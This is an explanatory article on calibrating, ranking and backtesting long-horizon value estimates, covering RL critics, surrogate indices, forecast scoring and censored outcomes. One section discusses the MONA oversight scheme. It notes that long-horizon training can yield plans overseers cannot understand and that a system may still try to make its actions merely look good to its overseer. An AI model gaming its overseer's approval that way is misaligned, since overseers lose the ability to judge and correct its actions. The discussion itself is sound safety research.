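# Calibrating and backtesting long-horizon value estimates when outcomes resolve slowly or never

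## What a long-horizon value estimate is and why it is hard to check

A long-horizon value estimate is a number that predicts how good the distant consequences of a situation or decision will be. A chess program produces one when it scores a position forty moves before the game ends. An economist produces one when she uses a year and a half of employment records to predict how a job-training scheme will affect employment over nine years. In both cases, somebody wants to act on the estimate before the consequences arrive, so the usual way to check a prediction, waiting for the outcome, takes too long to help with the decision.

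Researchers in econometrics, forecasting and reinforcement learning have worked on this problem. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program uses numerical rewards to learn which actions to take.

### A robot with two battery levels

An example from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook introduces all the terms needed here. A robot collects empty drink cans in an office. Its *state* is its battery level, high or low. Its *actions* are to search for cans or, when the battery is low, to go home and recharge. (This version omits the book's third action, waiting for someone to bring a can, to keep the sums simple.) After each action, the robot receives a number called a *reward*. It gets one point per can, and −3 if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot.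 A *policy* is a rule that gives the action for each state.

The book leaves most of the quantities open, so suppose the following. A search brings in two cans. If the battery starts high, it is equally likely to be high or low after the search. If it starts low, the search drains it 30% of the time, in which case the robot gets no cans and its rescuers recharge it to high. Going home to recharge takes one step and earns nothing.

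The *return* is the sum of the rewards that follow from a point in time, where each further step into the future shrinks a reward's weight by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

With γ = 0.9, four rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 2 contribute 2 + 1.8 + 0 + 1.46 = 5.26. The *value function* is the expected return from each state, or from each action in a state, under a given policy. Take the policy "search when high, recharge when low". The value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the robot ends up:

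v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [½ v(high) + ½ v(low)]

v(low) = 0 + 0.9 × v(high)

The solution is about 13.8 for high and 12.4 for low. If the battery is low and the robot searches once before returning to the policy, its expected immediate reward is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, compared with zero for recharging. But the full value of searching is 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 12.4 + 0.3 × 13.8), or about 12.0, while recharging is worth 12.4. Ranking the two actions by their expected reward after one step therefore gives the wrong order. Here the order reverses after two steps, when recharging leads by 1.8 to about 1.0 in expected discounted reward, but in the cases that make the subject difficult, the reversal may take thirty years.

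Lowering the discount factor γ makes the estimate quicker to check, but it can change which action is right. Here, searching on a low battery becomes the better action when γ is below about 0.43.

We could compute these values exactly only because we knew every probability. Outside toy problems, people use a *value estimate*, which is any approximation of the value function.

### Learning from later estimates

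The obvious way to learn a value function from experience is to visit a state many times, record the return that followed each visit, and take the average. That requires the returns to have come in. *Bootstrapping* avoids the wait. The learner moves each estimate toward the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the state that comes next:

V(S_t) ← V(S_t) + α[R_{t+1} + γV(S_{t+1}) − V(S_t)]

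Here V is the current estimate and α sets the size of the correction. Sutton published the first formal results on such methods in 1988.

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a later chapter of the textbook, illustrates the difference with a drive home from work. On leaving the highway, the driver expects the rest of the trip to take 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, the driver expects another 10. It takes 13, so the estimate at the highway exit should have been 23 minutes and was 8 too low. A learner that waits until the end of the trip can correct the full 8-minute error. A bootstrapping learner can update while still behind the truck, but it finds an error of only 5 minutes, because the 10 minutes elapsed plus the 10 predicted exceed the original 15 by 5. The update misses the other 3 minutes because the later estimate was itself 3 minutes too low.

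*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) describes how errors at later states travel backward through the updates and can compound on the way. This hardly matters on a 45-minute drive, but it can matter over thousands of steps.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured this on a task simple enough to have known values. The states form a line, and in each state one of two actions moves the agent forward while the other sends it back to the start. They trained two kinds of network on lines of 256 to 4,096 states. One bootstrapped at every step, and the other added up 64 real rewards before bootstrapping. Both matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step networks were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the end of the line. Larger networks and slower learning helped little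 or not at all.

This is a toy problem built for the purpose, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that a setting they did not try might make the one-step learner work. Still, the errors were largest in the states farthest from any outcome, where they are hard to check because a tester has the fewest outcomes to compare with.

### The forms an estimate takes

In reinforcement learning, the estimate usually comes from a learned network that takes a description of the state (and perhaps an action) and outputs a number.

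Economists and medical statisticians more often use a *formula on proxies*. A proxy is a quantity measured early that stands in for the distant outcome, such as tumour size for survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several proxies into one prediction of the long-term outcome, called a surrogate index. The method needs data from an experiment that records who received the treatment and their proxies. It also needs a second dataset that records the proxies and the long-term outcome, but not necessarily any treatment.

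Suppose a school authority tries smaller classes and wants to know the effect on graduation. The experiment raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If a regression on older pupils links each maths point to a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the graduation rate, and each reading point to a rise of 1 percentage point, the estimated effect is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points. Applied to a real Californian job-training programme, the method used six quarters of data to produce estimates close to the effects that the programme's experiment found over nine years. The method assumes that the treatment affects the distant outcome only through the proxies, such as the test scores in the school example. Smaller classes might also build character in ways that test scores don't measure, and then the formula would miss part of the effect.

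The remaining form is a *judgement*, by a forecaster or by an overseer who scores proposed actions. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed probabilities that specialists and generalists gave in 1988 and 1997 for events within 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists did better than the generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on changes to borders, so a good record in one domain is weak evidence about another.

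An estimate's form affects which tests are practical. A tester can run a network or a formula on ten thousand old cases in an afternoon, but people are slower and cannot forget the outcomes they already know.

### Why judge actions by an estimate at all

Training an AI system directly on the distant outcome would avoid the need for an estimate, but the score rarely captures exactly what the designers wanted, and training over many steps can produce a plan that scores well in a way no human understands well enough to object to. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) therefore propose to train the system on immediate reward alone and rely on an overseer's approval of each action for foresight. They call this myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training then gives the system no reason to prepare something for later that the overseer would not have predicted to be good. The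 approval can come from people, other AI models, prediction markets or whole research projects, but it should not be based on observing what the action led to, because that would restore the incentive to pursue plans the overseer doesn't understand.

A system that learns only from what its overseers can foresee loses some performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Such a system would probably never learn that kind of move.

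The arrangement also depends heavily on the accuracy of the overseer's estimate. If the overseer overrates an action whose harm takes twenty years to show, nothing in training corrects the mistake, because the system does not optimise that far ahead and the outcome never enters its reward. The system also still has an incentive to make its actions look good to the overseer. The arrangement replaces the question of what an AI system might be planning with the question of how accurate the estimate is, which is an improvement only if someone can assess that accuracy.

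### Outcomes that come soon, late or never

An outcome is *resolved* once it has occurred and someone has measured it, so a tester can score the estimate against it. Some outcomes resolve quickly. For example, a simulated robot reaches its goal or falls over within minutes, and a tester can collect thousands of results in a day.

Other outcomes resolve late. The effects of early-childhood programmes on lifetime earnings, for example, can take decades to appear (Chetty, Athey and colleagues 2019). Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a well-designed experiment on forecasts of ten years or more takes at least that long to give results, so its author searched for old forecasts instead. The last of the 25-year forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues studied came due in 2022. By the time such a result arrives, the estimator that produced the forecast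 may be out of use, which is a particular worry with AI models that their makers replace every few months.

Some outcomes never resolve, because the forecast may be too vague to judge or the data may be missing. Open Philanthropy calls forecasts with missing data "practically uncheckable" and notes that a quantity a government agency measured reliably when the forecast was made may have no reliable measurement when the forecast comes due. An estimate for an action that nobody took also has no outcome to check it against. And because value is defined for a particular policy, if people switch policies partway through, the return they observe is not the one that was estimated.

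These difficulties often arise even in simulation. In benchmark tasks for long-horizon learning, the true value usually has no exact formula, and according to *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), any substitute for it has an error that grows with the horizon. In *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) contrast this with ordinary prediction, where a tester can compare predictions with the right answers. A tester of long-run value often has data only on single steps and must infer the long-run return from them.

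### Tested horizon and target horizon

The *target horizon* is how far into the future the outcomes that matter occur. The *tested horizon* is the furthest ahead that anyone has compared the estimate with real outcomes. When the tested horizon is shorter than the target horizon, part of the value has not been checked, and in a simple case we can calculate how large that part is.

If every step brings a reward of 1 forever, the return is 1/(1 − γ). The first T rewards contribute (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), and all later rewards contribute γ^T/(1 − γ). The share of value that comes after step T is therefore γ^T.

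| Tested horizon T | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 34.9% | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 50 steps | 0.5% | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 500 steps | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 60.6% |

Suppose an estimate is exactly right about the first 50 steps and 50% too high about the rest. Its total is off by about a quarter of one percent at γ = 0.9, which is too little to matter, but by 30% at γ = 0.99. A tester would need to observe 29 steps at γ = 0.9, 299 at 0.99 and 2,995 at 0.999 to bring the untested share of the value below 5%. If a step is a year and γ is 0.99, a nine-year follow-up leaves 91% of the value untested.

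These figures depend quite a bit on the assumption of equal rewards. In chess, the only reward comes at the end, so the untested share is 100% until the game is over. Where effects fade quickly, the untested share is much smaller than γ^T.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning only from fixed-length segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data and in simple problems without randomness. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that shortening the horizon over which a learner bootstraps often improved performance. Shortening the horizon can help on most tasks and still be unsafe on some, and the short segments alone may not be enough to tell which tasks those are.

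Before any testing, somebody has to decide whether the size of the estimate must be right or only the ordering of the actions. The tests themselves each reach some part of the gap:

- For calibration, a tester groups resolved cases by predicted value and asks whether the average outcome in each group agrees with the prediction.
- Proxy tests compare the estimate with early measurements that ought to track the distant outcome.
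- In a backtest, the tester runs today's estimator on a past situation, as of that date, and scores it on what followed.
- Records of actions that a different policy chose can, with suitable corrections, show how the policy of interest would have done.
- The Bellman error is the gap between an estimate and the next reward plus the discounted estimate one step later, and a tester can compute it without any final outcome.
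- Forecasts for different dates, horizons and related questions should fit together, and a tester can look for places where they do not.
- In some simulators the true long-run value is computable, so a tester can measure the error directly at any distance.
- A test under optimisation pressure selects actions because they score well on the estimate, and then measures whether their true value is high as well.
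- For outcomes that nobody will ever see, a tester has to score the estimate against something other than the truth, such as the answers of other forecasters.

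## Deciding whether the size of the estimate or the ordering of actions must be right

Estimates can misstate how much each action is worth and still identify the best one. Whether that is good enough depends on the use. A city choosing between two bus routes needs to know which one will carry more passengers over twenty years, and if both forecasts are a million too high, it still picks the right route. If the city is budgeting for drivers, or deciding whether either route is a better use of the money than cycle lanes, the extra million matters. The size of an estimate also matters to a regulator who permits any design whose estimated safety is above some threshold, because a uniform overestimate lets through designs that are actually below it.

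Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* that people who evaluate policies usually want to pick a good one, so they should aim for a correct ranking rather than precise values. Ranking is the easier task, since inaccurate estimates can still put policies in the right order. Netflix has similarly tested a short-term measure by checking whether it leads to the same launch decisions as a longer-term one (see the section on proxies). The argument works when every option is on the list and the same estimator has scored them all. In practice, "do nothing" is often missing or has been valued by another method, and then the size of the estimate matters. Size also matters when the options differ in cost, because decision-makers have to subtract the cost from the estimated benefit.

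### Measures of size and of order

Q(a) is the true value of action a in a given situation, and Q̂(a) is its estimate. Suppose five actions, A to E, have true values of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10, and estimates of 0.65, 0.75, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.20.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | average of Q̂(a) − Q(a) | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | the same average, ignoring the signs of the errors | 0.10 |
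| Pairwise accuracy | correctly ordered pairs ÷ all pairs with different true values | 8 of 10 |
| Top-action accuracy | share of situations in which the action with the highest Q̂ also has the highest Q | 0 of 1 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an action's true and estimated rank among n actions (without ties) | 0.7 |
| Regret@k | highest Q of all the actions − highest Q among the k actions with the highest Q̂ | 0.10 for k = 1 or 2; 0 for k = 3 |

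The mean error is zero, but the estimate ranks the best action third. The resulting loss in value depends on the *action gap*, the difference in true value between the best and second-best actions. Here the gap is 0.10, which is also the regret because the estimate ranks the second-best action first.

Jin and colleagues divide regret@k by the difference between the best and worst true values to compare tasks with different reward scales. In the example, this gives 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14, for k = 1. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) explain in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if somebody can try out k options for real and keep the best, regret@k is what they still lose by not trying the others. When outcomes take twenty years, nobody can try out the shortlist first, so regret@1 is usually the number that matters.

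### How a calibrated estimate can choose badly

Calibration only requires predictions to be right on average among cases given the same number. Suppose two actions are worth 0.60 and 0.62, and a predictor gives 0.61 to both. It is perfectly calibrated on these cases but doesn't help in choosing between them. A second predictor gives them 0.20 and 0.25, which are both about 0.4 too low but in the right order. If the question is instead whether each action is worth more than 0.5, the first predictor is right about both and the second is wrong about both.

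The predictor that answers 0.61 at least does little harm, since a coin toss between the two actions loses 0.01 on average. A calibrated predictor can also prefer the wrong action. Imagine two towns that each have to choose between classroom training and a wage subsidy, where the value is the share of participants in work ten years later:

| | Classroom training | Wage subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| True value in Northtown | 0.5 | 0.6 |
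| True value in Southtown | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Prediction for either town | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The predictor uses the type of programme but not the town, so it predicts each programme's average over both towns. It is perfectly calibrated, because outcomes average 0.7 when it predicts 0.7 and 0.4 when it predicts 0.4. But Northtown follows the predictions, picks classroom training and loses 0.1. More records from the same two towns would not help unless the predictor also distinguished between them.

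A tester can find this error by comparing the two programmes within each town. Testers should likewise measure pairwise accuracy on pairs of actions available in the same situation. Accuracy on pairs from different situations mostly measures how well the estimate separates easy situations from hard ones, which doesn't help someone choose between the actions available to them.

### What a limit on the error guarantees

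There is one simple link between size and order. Suppose no estimate is off by more than ε. Let a* be the best action and â the one with the highest estimate. Then

Q(a*) ≤ Q̂(a*) + ε ≤ Q̂(â) + ε ≤ Q(â) + 2ε

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because â has the highest estimate. So the regret is at most 2ε. The regret can equal this bound. If two actions are worth 0.60 and 0.50 and both estimates are 0.55, then ε is 0.05 and choosing the worse action loses 0.10. The bound also implies that when the action gap is larger than 2ε, the action with the highest estimate is always the best one.

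Some judges only compare options and never produce a number. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes a robot planner with such a component. Because there is no number to calibrate, the paper measures the component's regret and adds it to the bound, which becomes twice the value error plus the ranking regret. The same approach would suit a human overseer who is willing to say which of two plans is better but not by how much.

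When action gaps are small, the bound is nearly useless. With the actions from before, worth 0.60 and 0.62, and an error limit of 0.05, the bound guarantees a loss of no more than 0.10, but choosing the worse action loses only 0.02. A coin toss would also meet the guarantee, so meeting it isn't evidence of an ability to choose the better action.

One could reply that small gaps hardly matter, since confusing two nearly equal actions costs little. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) makes this argument: mistakes are likely where the gap is small and cheap, and unlikely where it is large and expensive. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) adds that the damage is greatest when the gap is about as large as the noise in the estimates. We can check this for two actions if the error in their estimated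 difference follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.10:

| True gap | Chance of choosing wrongly | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46% | 0.005 |
| 0.075 | 23% | 0.017 |
| 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.0004 |

This is reassuring only if the errors are noise. The 2016 work also warns that when bias spreads between states during bootstrapping, even a much worse action can look best because it leads to a region where the estimates are badly biased. This is probably the more serious problem for long-horizon estimates, because errors grew with distance from the outcome in Park and colleagues' experiment.

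Small losses can also add up. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out that the action gap measures the value lost by departing from the best action only once. A policy that departs from it at every step can lose up to 2ε each time, for a discounted total of up to 2ε/(1 − γ), or 200ε at γ = 0.99. This is a practical concern for the simulated bicycle that Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) used in *Increasing the Action Gap*. Each step lasts a hundredth of a second and a successful ride often takes 50,000 steps or more, so almost no single action makes much difference, but enough wrong actions will keep the rider from reaching the destination.

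Summarising a problem by its typical action gap can also mislead. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested whether small gaps explain why learners do badly with low discount factors. Neither the absolute size of the gaps nor their size relative to the values explained it, and the paper proposes that the cause is instead large differences in gap size between states. This is a reason to report accuracy separately for small and large gaps.

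### Picking the next step in a maths problem

Language models are unusually good for testing rankings because researchers can restart them from any point in a text. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) used this to examine the value networks in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for training language models. The model solves a maths problem step by step and gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct. The value of a partial solution is therefore the probability that the model will finish it correctly, which the value network (often called a *critic*) estimates.

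To get the true values, they had the model continue each partial solution 256 times and took the share of correct answers. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of this share. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, the network's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% during training. Simply averaging a few fresh continuations was right 70–90% of the time. (The section on simulators returns to critic benchmarks with reference values of this kind.)

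Averaging 256 continuations still gives a noisy estimate. At a true value of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.03, so even a perfect prediction would fall outside the 0.05 margin about one time in nine. The 65% figure therefore slightly understates how accurate the predictions are.

Ranking was much worse. From a shared starting point, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps and checked whether the network gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training it did so about as often as chance (one time in five), and it improved only slightly. Yet its *explained variance*, a standard measure of how much of the variation in true values a critic captures, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic.

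These results are easier to reconcile if most of the variation is between problems. Suppose success rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 across problems, but only 0.05 across the possible next steps within a problem. A network that predicts only each problem's average would explain 97% of the variance but could not choose between any two steps within a problem.

The near-chance result does not show how much the wrong choices lowered the probability of success. Most steps barely change that probability, and top-action accuracy counts a choice 0.01 below the best step the same as one 0.5 below it. The estimates from fresh continuations picked out the best step with high accuracy in the same test, so the differences were large enough to detect despite any noise in the reference values, and the network missed them.

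Later critics do better, but not by much. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary critics, which output a number directly, with critics that write out their reasoning before giving a score. The table shows how often each picked the best candidate.

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
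| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Increasing the size of the ordinary critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters did not reliably reduce their error. The reasoning critic still failed to pick the best of eight candidates two times in three. Without the regret, we can't tell whether its wrong picks were usually almost as good as the best candidate or much worse.

In a November 2026 experiment, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*) tested a critic on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text commands. The critic ordered only 57% of 195 pairs of actions correctly, but using it still improved the agent's choices. The agent's success rate was 56.9% when it took the most common of four candidate actions at every step, and 70.4% when it used the critic to choose among the four by valuing the state that each one really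 led to.

This is partly because the critic was most accurate when the values it gave the two actions were furthest apart. Its accuracy was 53% for the half of the pairs with the closest values and 71% for the quarter with the largest differences. In 12 pairs, one action led to success in all three trial continuations and the other in none, and the critic ranked 11 of these pairs correctly.

The 57% is also probably too low. Gao and colleagues estimated each action's true value from only three continuations and kept the pairs whose estimates differed. Two actions that each succeed exactly half the time would get different estimates 69% of the time, and no critic can do better than chance at predicting which estimate is higher.

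### Better sizes with little change in order

In *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Chen, Zhou and colleagues measured size and order separately for the same estimates. They worked with agents on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that meets a request. An existing training method values each action by what happened afterwards in that one attempt, so a sensible action gets a low value if the agent blunders ten steps later.

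The ConCal method groups attempts at the same task that took the same action in the same state and reached the same next state. It then moves each attempt's estimate toward the group average. In a group of n attempts, the average gets a weight of n/(n + 1) and the attempt's own estimate gets the rest. Suppose three attempts pass through the same step, after which one succeeds and earns a reward of 10, while the other two fail and earn 0. Ignoring discounting, the average is 3.3, so the successful attempt's estimate falls from 10 to 5 and the other two rise from 0 to 2.5. ConCal carries these adjusted values back to earlier steps, so the estimates there also use information from the other attempts.

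To test the estimates, Chen and colleagues split the eight attempts at each task into two sets of four. They computed estimates from one set, compared them with the returns in the other, and then swapped the sets. Before measuring the error, they subtracted the average value of the actions being compared, so that only differences between actions counted.

| | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in squared error of the differences | 34.3% | 16.8% |
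| Pairs in the right order, single attempt | 58.8% | 74.5% |
| Pairs in the right order, ConCal | 61.2% | 81.8% |
| Number of pairs | 405 | 137 |

They also ran a control that rescaled the single-attempt estimates to match the spread of ConCal's without changing their order. This reproduced most of the reduction in error, so most of the reduction came from making the differences a better size. A tester who looked only at the error would have greatly overestimated how much the ordering had improved.

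The improvement in ordering is about ten pairs on each benchmark, and the reference values come from at most four attempts, so I would not put much weight on the exact percentages. Agents trained with the method succeeded more often. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 90.9% to 95.3% on ALFWorld and from 73.8% to 79.7% on WebShop, averaged over three runs. Some of this gain may come from better size estimates, because the training makes larger adjustments where the estimated differences are larger. The method can also introduce errors, because it matches attempts on what the agent observed, and two attempts that look the same may differ in their earlier history or in how many steps they have left.

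### Selecting whole policies

So far the choice has been between single actions, but often somebody has to choose among many trained policies. Paine and colleagues studied this choice for *offline* reinforcement learning, where a system learns only from existing records. They trained 256 policies per task on simulated control problems, varying the learning algorithm and settings such as network size and learning rate. To find each policy's true value, they ran it in the simulator for 100 episodes. They then tested how well a critic's estimate, averaged over starting states, ranked the policies.

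The critics produced during training overestimated the values on every task. The overestimate varied by algorithm, so it affected the ranking of policies, which a uniform overestimate would not have done. It was largest for D4PG, which lets the policy move away from the recorded behaviour toward actions with higher estimates. In extreme cases, on simulated humanoid tasks, D4PG appeared to produce the best policy when it had produced the worst.

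Training a new critic for each finished policy, with the policy held fixed, helped a lot. For the two algorithms that keep a policy close to the recorded behaviour, the rank correlation was then above 0.9 on most tasks, and regret@5 was generally low and often close to zero. On the humanoid tasks, the rank correlation remained low for D4PG and for all three algorithms together. The estimates were therefore good enough for choosing among similar, cautious policies, but on the hardest tasks they were not reliable enough for comparing a cautious policy with an adventurous one. That comparison is often the important one, because people most need estimates for plans that depart from past practice.

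Jin and colleagues found a similar problem with other estimators. They tested four standard methods for evaluating a policy from records of other policies' behaviour, and each had a negative rank correlation on at least one task, so it tended to rank worse policies higher. With only ten policies per test, an estimator that ranked them at random would often score below zero (the standard deviation is 0.33). A single negative result is therefore weak evidence against a method, but it does show that a good result on one task may not carry over to another.

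Their alternative was to train a scoring model directly on the ranking of 30 policies whose performance they already knew. On new policies similar to those 30, it had the best rank correlation on 10 of 12 tasks and the best regret on all 12. On policies from different algorithms, it had the best rank correlation on 5 tasks and the best regret on 6. The method has two drawbacks for long-horizon problems. It requires a set of policies whose long-run results are already known, and its scores have no units, so they can't be used for a budget or a threshold.

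### Which measure to ask for

The table assumes that a tester has true values, or good approximations to them, for at least some cases.

| Decision | Measure to demand |
|---|---|
| Choose one action and live with the result | Regret@1 among actions in the same situation, reported separately for small and large action gaps |
| Shortlist options for a real trial | Regret@k, with k set to the number of options the trial can include |
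| Choose between two options | Pairwise accuracy on pairs of the same kind, with the true gap for each pair |
| Put many policies in order, for example to fund them from the top down | Rank correlation, both within each type of policy and across types |
| Make many small choices in a row | The true return of the whole policy that results, since accuracy on single steps can hide losses that add up |
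| Set a budget | Mean error and calibration over the range of values expected |
| Compare with an outside option | Calibration close to the value of that option |
| Weigh benefits against costs | Error in the differences between options, in the same units as the costs |
| Apply a safety threshold | Calibration just above the threshold, and the share of approved cases whose true value is below it |

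## Measuring calibration when only some outcomes have resolved

Setting a budget or a safety threshold requires calibrated estimates, and a tester can measure calibration only on resolved outcomes. For long-horizon estimates, these are usually an unrepresentative minority. The basic method is easiest to understand when every forecast has resolved.

### Scoring forecasts that have all come due

Before seeing any outcomes, the tester fixes the estimates, their grouping and the scoring date. On that date, the tester compares each group's prediction with its average outcome. Reconstructing an old estimate after seeing outcomes risks leakage, which the section on past episodes covers.

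Imagine a development bank that made 100 loans and gave each one a probability of default within ten years. Ten years later, it draws up a *reliability table*:

| Predicted chance of default | Loans | Defaults | Observed rate | Calibration term | Refinement term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 4 | 8% | 0.0002 | 0.0368 |
| 40% | 30 | 9 | 30% | 0.0030 | 0.0630 |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.0080 | 0.0480 |
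| All | 100 | 25 | 25% | 0.0112 | 0.1478 |

The *Brier score* is the average of (f − x)², where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The bank's score is 0.159, which is the sum of the last two columns:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k(f_k − x̄_k)² + (1/N) Σ n_k x̄_k(1 − x̄_k)

n_k is the number of forecasts in group k, f_k is their predicted probability, x̄_k is the observed rate and N is the total number of forecasts. The first sum measures calibration. The second, called *refinement*, is small when the groups separate loans that default from loans that don't. When the forecasts estimate a return instead of a probability, the average return replaces the observed rate, and refinement becomes the variance of returns within each group.

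If the bank had predicted 25% for every loan, it would have been perfectly calibrated but had a worse Brier score, 0.1875. This is one way calibration can penalise useful forecasting, a problem *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns about.

Some of the measured miscalibration is also due to chance. With these group sizes, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average calibration term of about 0.005, nearly half of the bank's 0.0112. Only the 80% group gives much reason for concern. If the true risk were 80% and the loans were independent, 12 or fewer defaults out of 20 would occur about 3% of the time.

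### Why early results mislead

Suppose that at the start of 2020 a forecaster gave a 30% probability to each of 100 questions of the form "will this happen by 2040?". Six years later, ten of the events have happened. Only those ten questions have resolved, because the others cannot resolve as "no" before 2040. The observed rate among resolved questions is therefore 100%, however good the forecasts were.

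Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and an ideal forecaster who knew the true probability of each one. At every check before the last deadline, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had predicted. The difference disappeared only once all the deadlines had passed.

The same bias appears in real data. Lehmann collected 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found 35 whose deadline was still in the future. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, and they captured it in 2021. Including these 35 questions, 1.7% of the total, raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points relative to the forecasts. Metaculus corrects for this bias in its public track record. In a set of twenty-year questions examined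 after six years, every resolved question has resolved before its deadline.

Questions about dates have the same problem. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* counted 41 questions about when an event would occur, of which seven had resolved, six of them early. Most of the first few to resolve would be early even if the forecasts were perfect, because the late events had not happened yet. The six early resolutions therefore don't show that forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress.

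The direction of the bias depends on the question's wording. "Will this treaty still be in force in 2040?" can resolve early only as "no", which makes forecasters look too confident that treaties last. If a set mixes questions like this with ones that can resolve early only as "yes", the opposite biases can partly cancel and hide miscalibration.

### Correcting for unfinished cases

Lehmann removes the bias by keeping only the questions whose deadline has passed, whether or not they resolved early. In practice, a tester groups all questions with the same starting date and horizon into a cohort and scores the whole cohort at the deadline. In the 2040 example, however, the tester would have nothing to score for another fourteen years.

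Forecasters can make their forecasts testable sooner by giving a probability for each year. In 2008, the US Geological Survey published probabilities of earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. Lehmann points out that nobody can score these 30-year probabilities fairly before 2038, but that yearly probabilities would have allowed a fair check at any time.

If the forecasters gave only a total risk for the whole period, the tester has to assume how that risk is spread over time. A 30% risk over twenty years, spread evenly, implies a 10% risk over the first six, since 1 − 0.7^(6/20) = 0.10, so ten events out of 100 would match the forecasts. But if the questions concern technologies still in development, the forecasters may have expected most of the events after 2030 and only three by now, in which case ten would suggest that their forecasts were too low. Either way, the check covers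 only six of the twenty years.

When cases started at different times, testers can use methods from *survival analysis*, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. It was developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive. A case is *censored* if observation stops before the outcome is known. *Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* increase the influence of cases that stayed under observation, so that they also represent similar cases that were censored.

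Suppose a charity drilled 100 wells ten years ago and another 100 five years ago, and predicted that each had a 40% chance of failing within ten years.

| | Older wells | Newer wells |
|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 100 | 100 |
| Failed in years 1–5 | 24 | 24 |
| Failed in years 6–10 | 16 | not yet known |
| Still working | 60 | 76 |

The ten-year outcome is known for 124 wells: the 64 that failed and the 60 older ones that still work. Among these the failure rate is 52%, so the prediction of 40% looks too low. The newer wells inflate this rate, because they add early failures to the count but cannot yet add any ten-year survivors.

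To correct this, let G(t) be the probability that a well stays under observation beyond year t. Every well was observed for at least five years. At five years, 152 wells were still working and observation ended for 76 of them, so G falls from 1 to 0.5. A well that failed gets a weight of 1/G, with G taken just before the failure, and a well that survived ten years gets 1/G at ten years. A newer well that still works gets no weight.

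- The 48 failures in the first five years count once each.
- The 16 later failures count twice each, which makes 32.
- The 60 ten-year survivors count twice each, which makes 120.

The weighted failure rate is 80 out of 200, or 40%, as predicted. The same weights also correct the Brier score. Without them, an incorrect prediction of 52% gets a better (lower) score than the correct prediction of 40%, at 0.250 versus 0.263. Weighting reverses the order, with 0.254 for the 52% prediction and 0.240 for the 40% prediction.

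The correction assumes that the newer wells will fail in years 6–10 at the same rate as the older ones did. That may be wrong if the charity switched to a cheaper pump five years ago. Statisticians call this assumption *independent censoring*, and *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) notes that the usual weights can be biased when the assumption fails. Prince, Bommert and colleagues (2025), in *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights*, make the weaker assumption that censoring is independent of the outcome among cases with the same recorded characteristics. If the charity had recorded the pump type and used both types in both periods, it could compare newer wells with older ones that have the same pump.

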